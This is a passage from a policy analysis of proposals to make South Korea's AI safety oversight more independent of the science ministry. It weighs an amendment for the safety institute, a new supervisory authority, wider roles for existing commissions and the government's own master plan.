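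In AI, the nearest substitute would be the foreign recognition of Korean safety tests that Kim wants. The argument that persuaded the ministry in 2011, that a respected regulator helps exports, would apply here too, but it would work only if foreign governments made independence a condition of recognition. Britain and the United States are unlikely to do so, since their own institutes would not meet that condition.

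## Proposals for more independent oversight

With no outside pressure, any change has to come from Korean politics. At the end of 2026, Lee Jeong-heon wanted to take the safety institute out of ETRI, the Human Rights Commission had recommended an independent supervisor, and a leading civil society critic wanted existing independent bodies to do more. The government was writing a national safety plan, and lawmakers had filed many amendments to the Basic Act. By early December, none of this had changed who supervises AI.

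### A legally independent safety institute

Lee made his proposal on 28 September 2026, together with his figures on the institute's six evaluators. 김 reported that he called for amending the Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and power over personnel. He described this as part of a national system for dealing with AI threats that are already visible, so his argument concerned capacity as much as conflicts of interest.

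Lee belongs to the governing Democratic Party and sits on the committee that handles amendments to the Act, so he is well placed to file a bill. The Korean press had not reported one by early December, and for now his statement is the only basis for judging the proposal.

The amendment would improve the institute's legal status by letting it sign contracts and answer for its own reports in court. ETRI's managers would then lose their legitimate reason to read a damaging report before publication. The institute would also stop competing for money inside ETRI and could recruit its own staff. But other people would still set its budget. If the science ministry made the budget request, ministry officials would weigh the evaluators' needs against the chips and models that the ministry wants to buy.

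Lee's reported statement does not cover the head's appointment, instructions or publication. These gaps matter because ETRI and the research council, despite their drawbacks, separate the institute from the minister. Without them, the institute could end up reporting directly to the ministry. NIA, which ran a benchmark in the sovereign model project, is a separate legal person but still carries out programmes for the ministry.

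To protect the institute from the ministry as well as from ETRI, an amendment would need several more clauses:

- a fixed term for the director in the Act itself, with a short list of grounds for dismissal
- a ban on instructions about individual tests, which would still let the minister set general priorities
- a duty to publish results within a set time, with narrow exceptions for trade secrets and for details that would help attackers
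- a budget that the government settles for several years at once
- a right to test any model that the state helps to pay for, before its release

The nuclear commission's law already contains some of these protections, and lawmakers could adapt its clauses instead of inventing new ones.

Separating the institute from ETRI would raise its costs, because it would have to run services such as recruitment that ETRI now provides. If it needed 15 administrators at a full cost of 100 million won each, they would cost 1.5 billion won a year, about a sixth of its present budget. That is too much to spend on administration for six evaluators, so independence makes sense only with a larger budget. The government could afford this, since matching the British institute's budget would take about 113 billion won more a year, or 1.8% of what the ministry plans to spend on AI performance and infrastructure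 in 2027.

The shortage of experts is harder to fix with money. Park Ji-hwan, who heads the AI reliability company ThinkforBL, told 김 that Korea has state programmes to train people in AI, chips and security, but none for AI reliability. His company trains such specialists, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the safety institute's own staffing supports his claim. If the institute left ETRI, hiring might even become harder at first, because ETRI can use its technology royalties to pay researchers more and the institute has no comparable income. Staff on loan from ETRI would also have to choose between the two.

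Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, wants private firms to share the testing. He told 김 that testing whether AI helps people with dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from testing whether a product makes teenagers addicted. Specialist firms would test in their own fields, and the institute would help them grow to a global standard. This would ease the shortage, but it would also give the institute an industry to promote. Evaluation firms usually depend on fees from the companies whose products they test, so someone would have to check their work, and the institute might be reluctant to criticise firms it had helped to build.

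A separate institute might also lose access to developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic may cooperate partly because they want good relations with a ministry that shapes the Korean market. But after a separation, the ministry could keep negotiating agreements and name the institute as the tester, much as British ministers negotiate access for their institute. Access is least at risk in the sovereign model project, because the ministry can make early testing a condition of its support.

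Delay is a smaller problem because Lee's proposal amends an existing law, which is the route the presidential council prefers. The Assembly amended the Act quickly in October 2026, when it changed the rules on training data. But that amendment helped the industry, and removing an institute from the ministry's influence would probably meet more resistance.

### An independent supervisory authority

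In 2020, long before the Basic Act existed, the Human Rights Commission told the National Assembly that a bill to promote the AI industry should also protect human rights, because AI could bring discrimination and surveillance, according to Park's *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*. The commission issued guidelines on AI and human rights in 2022.

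Yoo Seung-ik, a research professor at Handong University, told an Assembly hearing on 24 September 2024 that the commission had also recommended an independent and effective supervisory system. He said the government had launched the National AI Committee without setting up any system of regulation or supervision. He also wanted the law to specify where people harmed by AI could complain, according to Asia Economy's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*.

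At the same hearing, Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG AI Research, asked for a law centred on promotion and argued that regulation should aim to prevent misuse and leave the technology itself alone. The Assembly largely shared his view. Less than a year after lobbying for a lighter version of the Act, he became the minister in charge of enforcing it.

The commission next intervened over the Act's content. In April 2025 a group of lawmakers proposed suspending the duties on companies for three years after the Act took effect. On 1 September the commission sent the Speaker a resolution urging caution. It argued that the duties were necessary to keep AI transparent, safe and reliable from planning through to operation, according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025). The duties took effect on schedule in January 2026, but the ministry postponed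 most penalties through its grace period. The grace period did not need the Assembly's approval, so the commission had no bill to oppose.

Civil society groups have made similar complaints at each stage. Before the Act passed, four organisations asked the Assembly for more safety measures (MLex's *South Korea civil society groups demand AI law contain more safety*). Another group of organisations later asked the government to widen the high-impact category and add safeguards (MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand*). In January 2026, 17 organisations said that the draft action plan stressed the development and use of AI but neglected its risks, companies' accountability and data protection (MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026)). The groups mostly wanted stricter duties and stronger rights, which an independent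 regulator enforcing the same Act could not have provided without a change in the law.

Jang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, a Korean campaign group, distrusts the ministry's control. In an interview on 5 January 2026 for 김성이 (2026), *‘영향받는 자’의 권리*, she said that the ministry naturally puts promotion ahead of regulation because its main job is to promote high-tech industry. She also said that industry and elite officials monopolise the leadership of AI policy, which makes decisions opaque, and that critics have too few experts to challenge them. She still sees some gains for civil society in the Act. Campaigners kept out a clause that would have allowed AI products first and regulated them later, and they got "affected persons" into the definitions.

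But the Act does not give those people a clear procedure for obtaining an explanation or contesting a decision. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, Jang blames this on the industry and technology ministries' control of policy. To show why individuals need help, she describes an AI system that the Ministry of Justice planned for airport immigration. Technology firms trained their systems on about 170 million immigration records before public criticism stopped the project. People who thought the firms had used their data could not prove it, because the state would not confirm whose records were included. The Constitutional Court dismissed their complaint in 2026 because the project had already ended.

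An independent authority with inspection powers could have examined the records itself, without asking each complainant for proof. But the campaigners had also petitioned the privacy commission and requested a public audit, and Jang says they faced serious limits throughout. The case therefore supports strong inspection powers at least as much as it supports a new body.

The idea has some international backing. In 2023 the human rights commissioner of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, called for one or more fully independent authorities to supervise AI, according to the Council's *National human rights structures play a key role*. These authorities should have adequate resources and handle complaints. South Korea is not a member of the Council, and the phrase "one or more" leaves room for using existing bodies.

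The Korean debate has focused more on whether oversight should be independent than on how to design an independent authority. Judging by the nuclear reform, the Assembly would have to transfer at least three functions from the science ministry to a new authority: handling the largest developers' risk reports, deciding what counts as high-impact AI, and investigating and issuing orders. It would also have to put the safety institute under the new authority's supervision, as it put KINS under the nuclear commission's.

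Such an authority could do well on all five tests, although the president would probably choose its chair and the government would set its total budget. It would remove the most important source of ministry influence over enforcement, because an official deciding whether hiring software is high-impact would no longer work for the ministry that gave the company its grant. The science minister could still influence the authority by drafting amendments to the Act, funding the models it supervises and arguing against it as deputy prime minister. The maximum fine would stay the same until the Assembly raised it.

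Companies worry about overlap between regulators. A firm that sells hiring software may already answer to the privacy commission for its data and to labour officials for its effect on workers. But it also answers to the science ministry under the Basic Act, so moving the ministry's power to another body would not add a regulator. The complaint would be fair if the new authority also took on cases that other regulators handle. ITIF also wants the Assembly to change the Act's structure, but for the opposite reason, and it would still object because it sees the reporting duties themselves as the burden.

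An AI authority would be expensive. One a third the size of the nuclear commission's secretariat in 2014 would need about 47 people. Some could move from the ministry's AI Safety and Trust Policy Division, but the authority would have as much trouble finding good technical staff as the institute does. The law has produced almost no cases, which is a reasonable argument against paying for a full regulator now. However, an authority that opened only after a scandal would have to learn the work during a crisis.

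An independent AI authority could open fairly soon after the Assembly passed a law to create it. The nuclear commission opened just under four months after its law passed, and the privacy commission took on its new form about seven months after the 2020 vote. Both inherited staff who already did the work, while an AI authority could inherit only some of the staff it needed. Passing the law would take much longer. The government has just put the Basic Act at the centre of all AI legislation and is unlikely to propose taking it away from the ministry that administers it. A reform bill could also give the ministry a reason to extend the grace period until the new authority was ready.

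### A larger role for existing independent bodies

More immediately, Jang demands that the Human Rights Commission take part in the Basic Act's voluntary assessments of how AI affects people's rights. She complains that the ministry has monopolised the budget and staff for this work and assigns it to its own agencies, leaving out the commission, the state's specialist body on human rights. She accepts that the ministry handles security threats and technical safety well.

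According to Jang, the ministry's draft rules limited the assessment to matters such as privacy and discrimination, leaving out the rights to work and to health. Software that sets the pace for call-centre staff could pass such an assessment even if it made their work much harsher. Jang suspects the ministry does not know these rights well because other ministries handle them. If she is right, the problem comes from limited expertise as much as from a wish to help industry, and the commission could help with both.

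The commission has influenced another ministry's work in this way before. During Moon Jae-in's presidency, the finance ministry added a human rights item to its yearly evaluation of public institutions at the commission's request. The item had no legal force, but state companies began to follow it because their evaluation depended on it. In AI, the commission could similarly set the criteria for assessments that earn preference in public purchasing, or check a sample of completed assessments. Jang also cites European research that found assessments work only if the people affected take part and the company records how it responded to their objections.

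Jang's experience shows the limits of the commission. In December 2020 the start-up Scatter Lab released Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, which attracted about 750,000 users in two weeks. Complaints about hate speech and the misuse of private conversations forced the company to suspend it after about 20 days. Jang's institute complained to the Human Rights Commission, which rejected the complaint because the chatbot was not human. The rejection led campaigners to demand a policy on AI, and the commission then issued its guidelines. But its power to examine private companies still covers mainly discrimination.

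In April 2021 the privacy commission fined Scatter Lab and ordered it to correct its practices, in the first case of its kind against an AI company in Korea. An existing independent regulator therefore penalised an AI developer almost five years before the Basic Act took effect. The case also showed how much a regulator depends on records. When the commission asked how much of the data came from children under 14, the company said it did not know because it had not recorded this.

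Providers of high-impact AI must now keep records, which the science ministry can inspect. A short amendment could also let the privacy commission and the Human Rights Commission see those records when they investigate a complaint. They could then pursue cases that the ministry had chosen not to open. This would cost much less than creating a new authority.

None of these proposals would make the safety institute more independent. ETRI would still employ its staff, and the ministry would still influence its work and budget. The gain on the five tests would come from bringing in bodies that are already fairly independent.

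Relying too heavily on the privacy commission has risks. Jang says officials are discussing a change that would let developers use personal data for AI without consent if the commission approves. The commission would then decide which companies get valuable data, and might later have to penalise a company for misusing data the commission had let it use. This would be a smaller version of the science ministry's conflict of interest.

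Jang also wants separate laws for fields such as health care and employment, because the Basic Act exempts organisations that merely use an AI product. For example, if a hospital buys a diagnostic tool and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis, the Act does not let the patient demand an explanation from the hospital. European law puts duties on such organisations. Sector laws would let health and labour officials act without waiting for the science ministry. The health and labour ministries could also amend their existing laws, which the presidential council's framework allows.

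Companies could reasonably object to a second set of officials reviewing the same product. The assessments are also voluntary, so companies might stop doing them if they became stricter. Preference in public purchasing gives companies a reason to continue only if they sell to the state. Among companies with only private customers, a stricter assessment may therefore achieve less than a weaker one that they all carry out.

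### The government's own course

The science ministry's main response is its national AI safety master plan, due in December 2026. The Korean press had not reported its publication by early December. According to 김, the draft's three strategies are to build a national system for managing AI safety, strengthen the response to the most advanced AI, and make AI safe in people's daily lives. The first could in principle include changes to the safety institute's status, but the published outline does not mention any.

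The working group includes the ministry, the presidential council, Korean and foreign AI companies, two industry associations and experts in technology and law. The four specialist agencies that 김 names are the safety institute, NIA, the Telecommunications Technology Association and a policy research institute. Neither the privacy commission nor the Human Rights Commission is among them. The ministry says it will consult other ministries before it finishes the plan, so the privacy commission may still influence it.

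Lee Jin-su, the ministry's director of AI policy, said that the country needed a stronger national response to advanced AI and that the plan would take account of what companies and others in the field could accept. Considering what companies will accept is sensible for rules that thousands of firms must follow, but it is a poor basis for deciding how independent the institute should be, since a company has no reason to welcome an evaluator that can publish bad results about it. 이데일리's *‘국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜’ 속도…민관협의체 10월 본격 가동* (2026) reported that the ministry also links the plan to its goal of making Korea one of the top three AI powers.

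Even so, the ministry could put useful protections in the plan without a new law. It could require a safety test before each selection round of the sovereign model project and promise to publish the results. It could also agree in writing not to see the institute's findings before publication. A later minister could drop these promises, but doing so openly would be embarrassing. The plan will probably bring more money for safety, which would help the six evaluators whatever its effect on their independence.

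Kim's plans for the institute's next year include an AI safety portal where people can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the responsible agency. The institute intends to open it as early as the start of 2027. Kim also wants procedures for investigating accidents abroad that affect Korean users, including access to the logs that show what an AI agent did. Both would give the institute evidence without relying on developers' cooperation. If the institute published the number and type of reports, outsiders could also see whether the ministry acted on them.

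So far the ministry has added most of its new capacity where it has influence. On 30 June 2026 the ministry and NIA opened an AI Policy Centre at NIA's Seoul office to help with policy, legislation and studies of AI's effects, according to *인공지능정책센터 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다* (강, 2026). The centre can improve the ministry's rules, but research into the harmful effects of AI will come from an agency that also supports the ministry's promotion work.

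The ministry has also started an early review of the Basic Act, with a forum where industry, academics and civil society can discuss changes, as MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reported. This partly answers Jang's complaint that officials shut critics out when they wrote the law. But a forum that the ministry convenes is a weak place to argue for taking away its powers, and the critics still have to persuade the Assembly.

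Lawmakers have been busy as well. They filed nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. By 7 August seven had gone to the science committee and two were open for public comment. The bills that 안 describes fall into three groups:

- Safety and security: Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party wants the state to designate and manage high-risk models that could threaten national security or public safety. Kim Hyun, a Democrat, would make companies limit in advance what an AI agent can do. Chae Hyun-il, also a Democrat, would require public bodies to carry out security checks before they use AI.
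- Relief or clarity for companies: the Democrat Lee Hoon-ki would confirm that developers may train AI on data that is not personal. His party colleague Kim Woo-young would drop the labelling duty for simple editing, such as colour correction. Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party would divide labelling duties between those who develop an AI system and those who offer services with it.
- Wider protection: Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would add AI that assigns work or manages staff to the high-impact category. Another bill would add children and teenagers to the groups that the state must protect.

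As 안 describes them, none of these bills would change who supervises AI, and some would improve safety but increase the conflict of interest. The clearest example is Kim Sung-won's bill. If the science minister could designate models as high-risk, he would have to decide whether to designate models his own ministry had funded. Jeon's bill would protect more workers but also send more disputed cases to the ministry. Lawmakers who want stricter rules therefore have a reason to consider who will apply them.

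The argument for the government's course is that it avoids a reorganisation while the rules are new. Another regulator would have to rebuild the knowledge the ministry has gained by answering hundreds of questions from companies. A pause to gain experience is reasonable, but the grace period will show how well the ministry gives advice and very little about how fairly it enforces the law.

### The proposals against the five tests

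The table compares what each proposal would change, judged on the public statements and plans so far.

| | Lee's amendment | Independent authority | Larger role for existing bodies | Government's course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate legal status | Yes, for the institute | Yes, for enforcement; for the institute only if the law says so | The commissions already have it; the institute stays in ETRI | No change announced |
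| Head | Not covered | Fixed terms likely; the president would probably pick the chair | No change for the institute | No change announced |
| Budget and staff | Own budget and hiring; others set the total | Own budget and hiring; others set the total | No change for the institute | More money possible, through the ministry |
| Instructions | Not covered | The law could forbid them | The ministry cannot direct the commissions' cases | No change announced |
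| Publication | Not covered | The law could require it | The Human Rights Commission can publish its own opinions | Depends on the master plan |
| Influence it would remove | ETRI's control of staff and money | The ministry's choice of whether to enforce | The ministry's sole control of rights assessments | None so far |
| Influence it would leave | The ministry's funding, requests and enforcement | The ministry's role in drafting laws, its funding of models and the minister's rank | Control of safety tests and most enforcement | Nearly all of it |
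| Status in December 2026 | Public call; no reported bill | Recommendation | Demand from campaigners | Master plan due; review forum open; bills before the Assembly |

An independent authority would change the most, but it has the least political support. Lee's amendment would fit easily into the present legislative programme, but as he described it, it would still let the ministry shape what the institute tests and publishes. The two reforms would work best together, because if the Assembly made only the institute independent, the institute could publish a finding that a state-funded model was dangerous and the ministry could still decline to act. Shared access to records would be a useful intermediate step, because the privacy commission could then act on some of the institute's findings under its own law.

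The ministry could adopt rules on testing and publication for the sovereign model project immediately, before the new format begins in 2027. An amendment to Article 12 would be most useful before Kim's term ends on 11 November 2027, because the next director could then start with a term and protections guaranteed by the Act. If the Assembly misses that date, his successor will be chosen under the present rules and could serve until late 2030.
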